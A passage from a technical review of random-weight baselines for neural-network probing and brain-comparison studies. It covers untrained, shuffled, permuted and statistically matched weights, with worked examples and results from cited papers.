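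This can make the control too easy to beat. The activations may still contain the information, but in differences too small for a readout with limited data or a penalty on large coefficients to use. The trained network then scores higher partly because its activations are more spread out, even if training taught it nothing about the property. Transformers are less affected than the plain network in the calculation because they rescale their activations and add each layer's input to its output.

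Ridge regression, the usual readout for brain data, penalizes large coefficients, and a feature that varies little needs a large coefficient to have much effect on the prediction. Shrinking every feature by a factor of 7,776, as ten layers with default initialization do, is equivalent to multiplying the penalty by 60 million.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) report a milder version of this problem in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* They used ridge regression to read the positions of people and animals in synthetic scenes from DINOv3, a vision transformer. With a fixed penalty, R² was 0.88 for the pretrained network and 0.33 for the untrained one. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation doubled the untrained network's R² to 0.66. On a second set of features, it reduced the gap in correlation between the two networks from 0.41 to 0.22, so about half of the original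 gap was due to the fixed penalty. The untrained network still did clearly worse on the positions of the animals, which are small.

Choosing the penalty separately for each network, or giving every feature the same variance first, removes the effect of overall scale, but neither step helps if the activations vary along only a few directions. On three standard sets of synthetic images, Kutluozen and colleagues found that the untrained networks' activations had an effective dimension of at most 3.8, compared with 8.7 to 16.6 after pretraining.

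### Original weights or a new draw

A freshly initialized network is usually as good a control as the step-0 checkpoint for an average probe score. Zhang and Bowman's two untrained networks scored 93.7% and 93.8% on part-of-speech tagging, and 85.4% and 85.3% on supertagging. Using several random initializations is better than using the original weights alone, because it shows how much the score varies by chance.

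The choice matters more when measuring how far training moved a representation. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used RSA to compare image networks that differed only in their random initialization. The average correlation between two untrained networks was 0.62. If a researcher measured change from a new random initialization instead of the network's own, a network that hadn't changed at all during training would appear to have moved a long way.

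Measuring how training changed individual weights requires the network's original weights, and a new random draw cannot replace them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studies transcoders, small networks that learn to reproduce the computation of one layer of a language model with a large set of features. Some of these features are copies of single neurons in that layer. The researchers compared each feature's weights after training with its saved step-0 weights. The median cosine was close to zero for the neuron copies, while the other features had stayed close to where they began. This suggests that the other features depend partly on their random starting weights. A comparison with a new draw would have given cosines near zero for both groups, because two random vectors with thousands of entries are almost always nearly at right angles. Resetting one layer of a trained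 network to its initial state also requires the original weights.

### When the untrained network wins

Training can make a property harder for a probe to read, which gives a negative gap. In the table of sentence encoders above, training on translation lowers accuracy at naming a word in the sentence from 88.8% to 58.3%. An encoder trained to produce parse trees scored 10.3%. Translation depends on the meaning of the whole sentence, and nothing in the task particularly favors keeping each word easy for a probe to find.

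Hermann and Lampinen studied this effect with images in which they controlled shape, texture and color. They trained each network to classify one of these features, then probed for all three. Training made the classified feature easier to decode, unless decoding accuracy was already at ceiling. It made the other two harder to decode, though they stayed above chance. When color and shape both predicted the label perfectly, the network relied on color, and in some layers shape became harder to decode than it had been with random weights.

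Training favored the feature that had been easier to decode from the untrained network. In another experiment, with strings of ones and zeros, networks preferred a simple feature that was right 80% of the time to a complex one that was right 90% of the time. An untrained network can therefore serve as a baseline and also help predict which features training will favor.

A trained network can still represent a property when the gap is negative. Conneau and colleagues also trained an encoder to reproduce its input sentence, so its vector had to carry the words in some form. The probe found the right word only 17.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% before training. The researchers suggest that the encoder stores the words in a way that the probe can't easily read. The translation encoder also had a negative gap, but its 58.3% is far above chance on a task with 1,000 possible answers.

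### Claims that this control can test

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which looks for readable features in the raw dimensions of language models, uses fresh initializations to test whether those features come from training. Average scores were 0.76 to 0.84 for three trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 for untrained versions, where 0.5 is chance. Of the 175 features tested, none reached the threshold of 0.75 in untrained Qwen or Gemma, but 11 did in untrained Mistral. The paper attributes the untrained models' above-chance scores to similarities between input embeddings that survive random projection. The comparison is good evidence that training created the features, although it uses only one random initialization per model.

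A near-zero gap between the trained and untrained networks' scores is harder to interpret. Sometimes the score has no room to rise. In one experiment in *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (2025), a probe separated two classes perfectly before training and after each of 100 rounds of training, so the comparison couldn't detect any improvement. In other cases the probe tests for the wrong thing. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* probed a network that designs molecules, and the untrained version scored within 0.036 of the trained one on every property. On drug-likeness the scores were 0.581 and 0.586. Yet only the trained network could generate good molecules that chemists could make, so training had clearly taught it something that these probes didn't detect.

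A large gap between trained and untrained networks doesn't show which part of training was responsible. Millet and King's Dutch networks predicted brain activity better than untrained ones, but so did networks trained to classify everyday sounds. Averaged over the brain, the sound networks did about as well as the Dutch ones, and in the primary auditory cortex they did better. An untrained control is therefore not enough to support the claim that learning speech makes a network resemble the brain. A network trained on something else is a better control for that claim. Compared with the sound networks, the Dutch networks predicted activity better at the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes, where the brain does some of its higher-level speech processing.

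Fresh weights differ from trained ones in size as well as arrangement. If training doubled the standard deviation of the weights in each of ten ReLU layers without biases, the mean squared activation would become about a million times larger, even if the weights were otherwise random. Comparing a trained network with a fresh initialization can't separate this effect of weight size from the effects of anything the network learned.

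## Shuffled trained weights

Shuffling the trained weights destroys most of what the network learned but keeps the size of the weights. An entrywise shuffle randomly rearranges the numbers in a weight matrix. It preserves their histogram, and so their mean, variance and Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), but loses the arrangement that determined how strongly each input affected each unit.

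Using both a shuffle and a fresh initialization as controls can show how much of the gap between trained and untrained scores comes from the learned weight values and how much from their arrangement. In the invented example, a probe scored 82% on the trained network and 75% on an untrained one. If it scores 77% on a shuffled one, the learned values account for 2 of the 7 points and their arrangement for the other 5. This division is rough because shuffling the weights also changes the size of the activations.

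### Other kinds of permutation

Some permutations preserve more structure than an entrywise shuffle. In a convolutional layer, each small grid of weights is called a filter. Shuffling within each filter preserves that filter's values and therefore their sum. For example, a filter that detects edges might have positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other, adding up to zero. After the shuffle, it no longer detects edges, but it still doesn't respond to a patch of uniform brightness. Shuffling the whole layer would destroy that property too, because it mixes values from different filters.

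Researchers sometimes permute the head dimension of a transformer's attention weight matrices. This moves each vector of weights intact, so its norm doesn't change. The permutation damages the layer because the vectors no longer match the rest of it, which training fitted to the original order.

Permuting a trained network's hidden units can't serve as a random-weight control if each unit keeps its connections, because the network still computes the same function. In a network that computes W₂φ(W₁x + b), where φ is the nonlinear step, swapping two rows of W₁, the same two entries of b and the same two columns of W₂ leaves the output unchanged for every input. The hidden activations are the same numbers in a different order, so probes, ridge regression and RSA give the same scores as before.

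Consistent permutation has other uses. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) asked a language model to work out what a network did from its printed weights, and permuted the units consistently to check that the answers didn't depend on their order. Kundu confirmed in code that the permuted networks' outputs differed by less than 10⁻⁵ on 4,096 random inputs, but judged the control close to trivial even for this purpose.

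Kumar and Najan's column permutation moves each unit's outgoing connections and leaves the incoming ones in place, so it usually changes the function the network computes. But swapping the outgoing connections of two units that are always off, or of two identical units, leaves the function the same. In 8 of the 60 image classifiers they tested on one dataset, the permutation didn't change any predictions. It is worth checking that a permuted network's outputs have changed before using it as a control.

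### A worked example

Suppose a layer has the 100 × 100 weight matrix W = uvᵀ, where u and v each contain fifty +1s and fifty −1s. Each weight is the product of an entry of u and an entry of v, so 5,000 weights are +1 and 5,000 are −1. The layer computes the dot product of its input with v, which measures how well the input matches that pattern, and each of the 100 units receives the result with the sign given by its entry in u.

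The matrix responds to only one input direction, so it has one nonzero singular value. That value is the length of u times the length of v, or 10 × 10 = 100. The Frobenius norm is also 100, because its square is the sum of the squared singular values.

Shuffling leaves 5,000 weights of each sign and a norm of 100, but the singular values change completely. For a large random matrix with N rows, M columns and independent weights with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the largest singular value is about

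σ(√N + √M)

which is 10 + 10 = 20 here. The strongest direction used to account for the whole of the squared norm. It now accounts for 400 out of 10,000, or 4%, and the other 99 directions share the rest.

The effect on the activations depends on the input. This is the typical size of a unit's activation, before any nonlinear step, for inputs made of +1s and −1s:

| Input | Trained | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
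| The pattern v | 100 | about 10 |
| A random pattern | about 10 | about 10 |
| A pattern at right angles to v | 0 | about 10 |

In general, if a matrix has singular values sᵢ and input directions vᵢ, the squared length of its output, averaged over the inputs x, is

mean of ‖Wx‖² = Σ sᵢ² × mean of (vᵢ·x)²

Shuffling preserves the sum of the sᵢ², which preserves the average size of the activations if the inputs vary equally in every direction. In a trained network, they rarely do. When a layer's strongest directions match the inputs it receives, shuffling makes its activations smaller. In a stack of five layers like this one, each matched to the output of the layer below, shuffling would shrink the final activations by a factor of 100,000. Normalization layers can restore the size of the activations but not the match between layers.

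Shuffling can also make more information available. The trained layer discards everything about its input except the match with v. The shuffled matrix, like a random projection of the same width, almost certainly keeps all the information in the input. With enough training data, a probe would predict every linear property of the input more accurately from the shuffled matrix's output than from the trained layer's, except the one the layer learned to compute.

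### Permuted audio networks and the brain

Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, compared 19 trained networks with copies in which they had permuted the weights and biases within each stage. Other groups had built nine of the networks and didn't always report the distribution of the initial weights, so a faithful fresh initialization wasn't always possible.

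The brain data came from functional MRI scans of 8 people in one experiment and 20 in another, who all heard the same 165 two-second sounds. For each small region of the auditory cortex, the researchers fitted a ridge regression on 83 of the sounds and scored it on the other 82. They also scored a hand-built model of the auditory cortex, a bank of filters tuned to changes in sound across time and frequency.

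Most of the trained networks explained 60% to 75% of the variance left after allowing for measurement noise. All ten of the researchers' own networks and about half of the others beat the hand-built model. Every permuted network did worse than its trained version, and none beat the hand-built model. RSA gave the same pattern.

In the 15 trained networks that beat the hand-built model, deeper stages best predicted regions outside the primary auditory cortex, while earlier stages best predicted the primary cortex (p < 0.005 in all six comparisons). The architecture alone might have caused this, since deeper stages combine information over longer stretches of sound. But the permuted networks, which have the same architecture, showed no significant difference in best stage between the regions (p > 0.16 in all six).

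Earlier research had found that six response patterns account for most of the activity in the auditory cortex. Permuted networks were still fairly good at predicting the two that reflect a sound's frequency. Tuckute and colleagues suggest that a convolutional network makes frequency explicit whatever its weights are, because its input is already divided into frequency bands. Permutation worsened predictions most for pitch, speech and music, so the evidence that training matters is strongest for those three.

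Part of the gap may exist because the permuted networks' activations tended to vary along fewer dimensions than the trained networks' did, which limits any regression. This is the opposite of what happened in the single-layer example, probably because random nonlinear layers make inputs look more alike as depth increases. The researchers chose the ridge penalty separately for each stage and brain region, but that can't make up for missing dimensions. Still, dimensionality explained only about 20% of the variation in scores between stages, so it is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

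These results are compatible with Millet and King's, because Tuckute and colleagues compared the permuted networks with an acoustic baseline instead of adding them to one. A random network can add something to a set of acoustic features and still perform worse than those features when used by itself.

### Shuffled filters and visual texture

Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz (2018), in *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures*, tried both shuffled weights and newly drawn ones on the same data. Neurons in V2, the second stage of the visual cortex, respond more strongly to natural textures than to noise with the same spatial frequencies. Neurons in V1, the first stage, show hardly any difference. The researchers measured this preference as

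(response to texture − response to noise) / (response to texture + response to noise)

for 15 textures, both in recordings from 103 V2 neurons in macaques and in the second layer of a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier. They then chose the 103 units in that layer whose average preferences best matched those of the neurons. The error was the distance between the two sets of 15 preferences, measured on images left out of the fitting.

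The error was 0.22 with trained weights and 0.52 when both layers' weights were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Using a weighted average of all the units instead of choosing 103 gave almost the same contrast, 0.19 against 0.50. Shuffling the trained weights within each filter gave a slightly smaller error than the uniform weights, but the match was still poor, which is good evidence that the arrangement of weights within the filters matters.

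Laskar and colleagues suggest that the shuffled filters did slightly better because they kept the distribution of the trained weights. That is plausible, but the uniform weights differ from the trained ones in several ways, including their size, the shape of their distribution and the sum of each filter. Size alone may matter little, since multiplying all the responses by a constant doesn't change the preference score, but size can still affect the score through the network's biases and normalization steps. Drawing weights from a normal distribution with each filter's own mean and variance would show whether the shape of the distribution matters.

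### Reset networks

Permuted networks can also test whether an interpretability method finds things that aren't there. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) studied algorithms that search a transformer for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that accounts for one of its behaviors. Their own algorithm, ACDC, works backward from the output. It replaces the signal at each connection with the one from an altered input that doesn't call for the behavior, and deletes the connection if the model's predictions barely change.

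Reset networks are made by permuting the head dimension of each layer's query, key and value matrices, and the biases of any other layers. Despite the name, this doesn't return the weights to their initial values. The permutation disrupts the network's function but roughly preserves features of the activations, such as their average size in each layer. An entrywise shuffle wouldn't preserve these features.

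The test used a two-layer transformer that could continue a repeated sequence, predicting B after A if B had followed A earlier in the text. The algorithms searched the reset version for a circuit whose predictions matched the original network's. Since the reset network can't perform the task, a good match would mean that the algorithm had produced the behavior through its choice of connections.

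All the algorithms matched the original much better on the trained network. But two older methods, one that learns which components to keep and one that ranks attention heads by importance, also made progress on the reset network when they replaced deleted signals with zeros. The first also made some progress when it used signals from altered inputs instead. Conmy and colleagues conclude that these methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist. The test covers only one task in a very small model, and it doesn't show that the circuits ACDC finds are correct.

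### Testing claims about a matrix's spectrum

An entrywise shuffle is best suited to the claim that the spectrum of a weight matrix shows learned structure. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney made this claim in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). For a matrix W with N rows and M columns, where N is at least as large as M, they study the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N, which are the squared singular values divided by N. If the weights are independent, with mean 0 and variance σ², and none are extremely large, the Marchenko-Pastur law describes the spectrum of a large matrix. Almost all the eigenvalues lie below

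σ²(1 + √(M/N))²

Martin and Mahoney found that the spectra of modern networks have heavy tails, meaning that the density of eigenvalues of size λ falls slowly for large λ, roughly in proportion to λ^−α. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) reports such tails in nearly all large pretrained networks and links a smaller exponent α to better performance on new data.

A heavy tail in the eigenvalue spectrum could come from correlations between weights, as in the matrix uvᵀ, or from a few very large weights, which produce large eigenvalues even if the weights are independent. Shuffling separates these explanations because it removes the correlations but keeps every value, whereas a fresh initialization would change the values too. The comparison involves no inputs, activations or fitted readout, so the side effects of shuffling on activations don't matter.

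*SETOL* (2025) shows that the spectrum of a typical trained layer in a state-of-the-art network has a heavy tail, but follows the Marchenko-Pastur law after the weights are shuffled. The tail in that layer therefore comes from the arrangement of the weights. Independent initial weights have no such arrangement, so training must have produced it. The comparison doesn't show what the arrangement represents or whether the network uses it.

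Recent work has focused on layers that fail this test. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) and *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) use the software package WeightWatcher. It shuffles each layer's weights, fits the Marchenko-Pastur law to the bulk of the eigenvalues, and flags any eigenvalues far above the law's upper limit. Both papers call these outliers correlation traps.

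Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking*, counted traps in small networks that they trained for an unusually long time. Such networks can memorize their training examples early and learn a rule that works on new examples much later, a delay known as grokking. With still more training, test accuracy fell again. These are the figures for a small transformer that learned modular addition:

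| Phase | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Traps per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before grokking | 100% | 40% | 0 |
| After grokking | 100% | 97% | 0 |
| Late decline | 100% | 68% | 4.9 |

An image classifier and a larger transformer followed the same pattern. The trap count can therefore distinguish a network that hasn't yet generalized from one that has lost the ability, even when their accuracies are similar. *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026) also reports that test accuracy falls as the number of traps rises, and that a trap can distort the fitted exponent α. The shuffle is therefore a useful check on α too.

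The name "correlation trap" is misleading. A shuffle makes every arrangement of the weights equally likely, so an outlier that keeps appearing in shuffled matrices must come from the weights' values rather than their arrangement. In the 100-by-100 example, changing a single weight to 50 would raise the top singular value from 20 to about 52 wherever the shuffle put that weight. Adding 0.5 to every weight would have the same effect, because the layer would then respond strongly to the sum of its inputs. *SETOL* connects traps with an unusually large mean weight, and Prakash and Martin observe that traps often involve a layer's largest weights. They show that the trap count doesn't simply follow the overall size of the weights, but that check doesn't rule out a few very large weights as the cause.

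Prakash and Martin also found many traps in gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight language models from OpenAI. They suggest the models may be overfitted, but describe the trap counts as only screening evidence. This caution is justified, since some traps in their small networks were harmless, and removing others lowered accuracy.

### What the values still reveal

Traps are an extreme case of a general problem. Training changes the values of the weights as well as their arrangement, and shuffling preserves the values. The shuffled control therefore keeps any property that comes from the values, which makes it too strict for a claim about that property.

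For example, suppose training makes a layer sparse by setting 90 of its 100 columns to zero, so that the layer uses only 10 of its 100 inputs. After an entrywise shuffle, each unit still uses about 10 inputs, but they differ from unit to unit, and almost certainly every input reaches at least one unit. If the claim is that training made each unit depend on only a few inputs, the trained and shuffled weights will show almost no gap, even though the claim is true. The shuffle works well as a control for the claim that training selected those particular 10 inputs.

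Heavy-tailed weights can also raise the control's score. If a unit has one weight of 50 and 99 weights of ±1, and its inputs are independent with equal variance, 96% of the variance in its activation comes from the input with the large weight. A shuffled layer with many such units passes individual input features on almost unmixed, so a probe may find a property more easily than it would in a freshly initialized layer. Training produced that advantage, but subtracting the shuffled network's score would remove it from the estimate of what training added.

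Kumar and Najan provide some evidence that simple summaries of the weights carry information about what a network learned. They predicted the accuracy of 60 image classifiers from the norms, quantiles and singular values of their layers. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the average error was 7.5 percentage points, compared with 8.6 points for guessing the mean accuracy of networks with the same type of nonlinearity. The method failed on types of nonlinearity that weren't in its training data, and on networks trained to read handwritten digits. A shuffle preserves the norms and quantiles but not the singular values, so shuffled weights may retain only part of this information.

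## Random weights with matched norms, moments or covariance

A researcher can draw new random weights that share chosen statistics with the trained ones, instead of rearranging them. These statistics can be as simple as the norm of each weight matrix or as detailed as the directions in which the matrix stretches its inputs.

### Why training changes the size of the weights

Training often makes weights larger even when the data contain nothing to learn. One cause is cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers. If there are two classes and the network's score for the right one exceeds its score for the other by m, the loss on that example is

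ln(1 + e^−m)

At m = 2 the loss is 0.127. Doubling all the weights in a last layer without biases doubles m to 4 and cuts the loss to 0.018 without changing the network's predictions. Training therefore keeps enlarging these weights after the network classifies its training examples correctly.

Yu and Guth (2026), in *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, measured this growth in a network with six convolutional layers and a final classifying layer. They trained it on the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 with random labels, and separately on images made of random pixels. The network could only memorize the photographs' labels, and the random pixels had no structure at all. This is how many times larger the norm of each kind of weight became:

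| Weights | Photographs with random labels, 45 passes | Random pixels, 15 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 23.70 | 14.40 |
| Convolutional layers | 1.14 | 1.19 |
| Batch normalization | 1.05 | 1.01 |

Batch normalization probably explains why the convolutional weights grew so little. It rescales each unit's activations to a standard size, so larger weights in the layer before it don't change the predictions or reduce the loss.

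### Three levels of matching

Let W be a trained matrix with n rows, one for each unit, and d columns, one for each input. Norm matching multiplies a freshly initialized matrix W₀ by a single factor:

W′ = (‖W‖ / ‖W₀‖) W₀

where ‖W‖ is the Frobenius norm. Moment matching draws every weight independently from a normal distribution with the mean μ and variance σ² of the trained weights:

w′ᵢⱼ ~ N(μ, σ²)

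Heap and colleagues do this for whole transformers, including the embeddings. If μ is close to zero and the initial weights were normally distributed, moment matching and norm matching give almost the same control.

Covariance matching draws all of a unit's weights together, so that they have the correlations found in the trained matrix:

C = WᵀW / n

W′ = G C^½

Here G is an n × d matrix of independent standard normal numbers and C^½ is the matrix square root of C. Each entry of C is the average, over the units, of the product of their weights on two inputs. A large positive entry means units with a large weight on one input tend to have a large weight of the same sign on the other. The formula doesn't subtract the mean, so if every unit has a positive weight on an input, the control keeps the overall size of those weights but gives them random signs.

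On average, covariance matching also preserves the norm. Moment matching can miss simple patterns that covariance matching keeps. *Mimetic Initialization of MLPs* (2026) found correlations within the rows or columns of weight matrices in small networks trained from thousands of random starting points. A row can have a mean far from zero even if the matrix as a whole averages zero. For example, half the units in a layer might have all their weights at 0.5 and the other half at −0.5, so every unit responds to the sum of its inputs. Moment matching would mix positive and negative weights in each unit and destroy this response. In a covariance-matched layer, every unit would still respond to the sum, though with a random strength and sign.

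Researchers who change only part of a matrix need to match the norm of that part. *DV-Lens* (2026) intervened on selected columns of language models' weight matrices, then did the same to randomly chosen columns of nearly equal norm. The success rate was 30.8% for the selected columns and 3.1% for the random ones, so column norm can't explain the gap. However, the comparison used one random draw per setting, so it doesn't show how much the 3.1% would vary between draws.

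### When size makes a difference

In a ReLU network without biases, norm matching only multiplies each layer's activations by a constant, so RSA with cosines and a linear probe without a penalty give the same scores as for a fresh initialization. Norm matching matters if the network has biases, because a bias's effect depends on the size of the unit's other inputs, or if the readout penalizes large coefficients.

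The scale of the weights also matters in a transformer. Attention scores are products of query and key vectors, so tripling the query and key weights makes the scores nine times larger. Attention then concentrates on a few words instead of averaging over all of them. A transformer with norm-matched weights can therefore behave quite differently from a freshly initialized one, though which words it attends to is still random.

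### The rank-one layer again

The 100 × 100 matrix W = uvᵀ in the earlier example responds only to the pattern v, and the entries of u determine the sign of each unit's response. Half the weights are +1 and half are −1, so their mean is 0 and their variance is 1. Moment matching replaces them with 10,000 standard normal draws, and the resulting matrix has a largest singular value of about 20, the same as after a shuffle.

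Covariance matching gives a very different result. Since uᵀu = 100,

C = v uᵀu vᵀ / 100 = vvᵀ

Each unit's new weights are therefore v multiplied by one random number gᵢ, and the new matrix is W′ = gvᵀ. Its only nonzero singular value is the length of g times the length of v. The length of v is 10 and the length of g is usually between 9.3 and 10.7, so the singular value stays close to 100.

| | Trained | Moment-matched | Covariance-matched |
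|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 100 | about 20 | about 100 |
| Typical activation for the pattern v | 100 | about 10 | about 100 |
| Typical activation for a random pattern | about 10 | about 10 | about 10 |
| Typical activation for a pattern at right angles to v | 0 | about 10 | 0 |

The covariance-matched layer still responds only to v, but its individual units respond differently from those in the trained layer. In the trained layer, every unit responds to v with +100 or −100. In the control, a unit with gᵢ = 2 responds with 200, one with gᵢ near 0 hardly responds, and the signs are unrelated to the original ones. This disrupts the next layer, where a trained unit with weights u would receive an input of 10,000 from the trained layer when the pattern is v. After covariance matching, it receives about a tenth of that, with a random sign.

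Losing the units' roles makes no difference to a linear probe on the layer itself. Suppose the layers below keep their trained weights and the probe reads the activations before the nonlinear step. The control's activations are then an invertible linear transformation of the trained layer's, so a probe without a penalty gets exactly the same score from both. RSA based on distances gives nearly the same score too. The squared distance between the activations for inputs x and y is

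‖Wx − Wy‖² = n (x − y)ᵀ C (x − y)

which depends on W only through C. In the control this holds on average, with a typical error of √(2/n), or 14% for 100 units. A probe or RSA can therefore show a large gap only after a nonlinear step or in later layers, whatever the layer learned.

### Does pretraining help only by setting the scale?

Much of the evidence on matched weights comes from medical imaging. Researchers in this field often take a network pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labeled everyday photographs, and fine-tune it, or continue its training, on medical images. Pretraining might help because the network reuses what it learned from the photographs, or because the pretrained weights are a good size to start from. Moment matching can separate these explanations. These studies measure how quickly or how well the network learns the new task, so their results don't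 transfer directly to probes of frozen activations.

Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Transfusion*, fine-tuned ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They found that moment-matched weights made it learn considerably faster than default random weights did. These are its final AUC scores, in percent:

| Training images | Default random weights | Moment-matched weights | Pretrained weights |
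|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| 50,000 | 95.3 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| 100,000 | 95.9 | 95.8 | 96.0 |

With 10,000 images, random weights with matched moments gave 1.1 of the 1.5 points that pretraining added. With 100,000 images, pretraining hardly improved the final score, so there was almost no gain to explain. Networks learned about as fast from shuffled pretrained weights as from weights drawn from a normal distribution, which suggests that the shape of the distribution matters little. Raghu and colleagues concluded that speeding up learning further might require modeling the correlations between weights. They also found that using the actual pretrained weights in the lowest layers sped up learning, so the learned features did help.

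These experiments also show that normalization layers need separate treatment. These layers store averages of the activations from earlier training, which don't fit a network with new weights or inputs. Raghu and colleagues reset them to neutral values, and found that copying the pretrained values gave the slowest learning of the three options they tried.

Romero, Interian and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted transfer learning to improve performance in small medical physics datasets*, reached the opposite conclusion with less data. They trained networks to detect disease in chest X-rays with 50 to 2,000 training images. Real pretrained weights were significantly better than moment-matched weights (p = 4.6 × 10⁻⁷), which were not significantly better than the default ones. They argue that Raghu and colleagues had enough data for a network to learn good features from scratch, which hid the value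 of the pretrained features.

Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, tested this explanation on five datasets and four architectures. The table shows results for ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a vision transformer, on four of the datasets. The scoring measure differs between tasks, so scores are comparable only within a task.

| Task and number of images | Network | Default | Moment-matched | Pretrained |
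|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs, 3,662 | ResNet-50 | 0.845 | 0.848 | 0.888 |
| | DeiT-S | 0.684 | 0.721 | 0.894 |
| Skin lesions, 25,331 | ResNet-50 | 0.664 | 0.635 | 0.795 |
| | DeiT-S | 0.576 | 0.607 | 0.824 |
| Chest X-rays, 224,316 | ResNet-50 | 0.796 | 0.794 | 0.800 |
| | DeiT-S | 0.740 | 0.734 | 0.792 |
| Lymph node tissue, 327,680 | ResNet-50 | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.960 |
| | DeiT-S | 0.921 | 0.916 | 0.962 |

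Pretrained weights beat moment-matched ones in all 20 combinations of dataset and architecture, though sometimes by no more than the variation between runs. Moment-matched weights beat the default initialization in only 10 of them. Matsoukas and colleagues say that the small benefits of pretraining for convolutional networks on the two largest datasets come mainly from the weight statistics. Their results support this for ResNet-50 on lymph node tissue, but not on chest X-rays, where moment matching gave no improvement.

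They also kept the pretrained weights up to a certain layer and used moment-matched weights above it. For convolutional networks, the number of pretrained layers made little difference on large datasets, while each additional one helped a little on small datasets. The vision transformer improved sharply with the first few pretrained layers and then leveled off. An untrained transformer has to learn to attend to nearby parts of an image, which a convolutional network does by design, and the medical datasets may be too small for it to learn this.

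Raghu and colleagues were therefore right about a special case, a convolutional network with plenty of data that looks nothing like ImageNet. Pretrained features matter more when there is little data or the architecture is less specialized. Differences in learning rate, the step size of each training update, may also help explain why moment matching did so little for Matsoukas and colleagues. They chose a separate learning rate for the default weights, three times the rate for the others. If a good weight scale helps mainly by making training updates more effective, a better learning rate could provide much of the same benefit.

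### Networks rebuilt from their covariances

Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, tested how much of a trained network's accuracy survives if all its hidden layers have covariance-matched weights. The layers have to fit together for this to work. In the rank-one example, the next layer received a weak signal because the units of the layer below had lost their roles. Guth and colleagues correct this with an alignment step. They build the network from the bottom up and do the following after drawing each layer:

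1. Run the same training images through the trained network and the partly built one, and record the activations φ(x) and φ′(x) at the new layer for each image x.
2. Find the rotation A that brings the activations Aφ′(x) as close as possible to φ(x). To do this, add up φ(x)φ′(x)ᵀ over all the images, write the sum's singular value decomposition as USVᵀ, and set A = UVᵀ.
3. Draw the next layer's weights with the trained covariance and multiply them by the rotation, giving W′ = G C^½ A.

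In the rank-one example, A rotates g to point along u, and the next layer's unit again receives an input of about 10,000. The rotation comes from the trained network's activations, so an aligned control contains more information about the network than its covariances alone provide. Researchers should report whether their control uses alignment.

Guth and colleagues used a network with seven hidden layers on CIFAR-10. Its spatial filters are fixed wavelets, and it learns only how to combine their outputs. At the largest width they tried, it had these accuracies on test images:

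| Hidden layers | Final classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | 92% |
| Covariance-matched | Trained, then aligned | 85% |
| Covariance-matched | Retrained | 89% |

Retraining the classifier recovers 4 of the 7 lost points, so those 4 were lost because the classifier fit the new activations poorly. The other 3 depend on features of the hidden layers that random draws with the same covariances don't reproduce.

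The learned covariances may account for only part of the 89%. Guth and colleagues note that most comparable methods without learned features stay below 83%, but one reached 90%. Comparison with a network that has the same wavelets, freshly initialized random weights in the hidden layers and a retrained classifier would show how much the covariances add.

The approximation got worse in narrower networks, and it failed for networks of practical width trained on ImageNet. The result also depends on the fixed wavelets, because ordinary convolutional networks learn filters that respond to particular orientations and spatial frequencies, and a single normal distribution can't reproduce those filters.

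*HalfNet* (2026) gives related evidence from a network that keeps its weights random and learns only the covariance of the distribution they are drawn from. Its accuracy rises smoothly as the covariance is allowed more dimensions, and the paper concludes that this low-dimensional structure captures much of the predictive power of trained layers.

Guth and colleagues also found that training mostly stretched the initial weights along certain input directions and barely changed the units' positions relative to one another. The trained weights were therefore close to G C^½, with G equal to the initial weights. A covariance-matched control needs a new random draw for G, because using the step-0 checkpoint would almost recreate the trained network and leave little difference to measure.

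### Covariance learned from random labels

A network can learn useful covariances without learning anything about its task. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proved this for the first layer of a network trained on random labels in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020). Their proof assumes normally distributed inputs with mean zero and initial weights that favor no direction. After training, the weights have mean zero across possible training runs, and their covariance has the same principal directions as the input covariance.

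The proof relies on symmetry. Flipping along one of the inputs' principal directions leaves the distributions of both the inputs and the initial weights unchanged, and random labels carry no information about the inputs. Training therefore favors neither side of that direction, so the distribution of trained weights must have the same symmetry. This determines the directions but not how much the weights vary along each. In experiments, this variation tended to rise and then fall as the variance of the inputs increased.

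Real images don't satisfy the assumptions exactly, but Maennel and colleagues found approximate alignment in networks trained on CIFAR-10, with both random and real labels. They also showed that this alignment helps with later training. Pretraining on random labels made a small convolutional network learn real labels faster, and drawing new filters with the pretrained covariance gave the same benefit, within measurement error. They rescaled the pretrained weights to their initial norm throughout, so larger weights can't explain the result.

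They also built useful weights without pretraining, by computing the principal directions of the inputs to each layer. After 100 training steps, test accuracy on real labels was 40% with three convolutional layers built this way and 31% with ordinary random weights. After 1,000 steps, the gap had narrowed to 56% against 53%.

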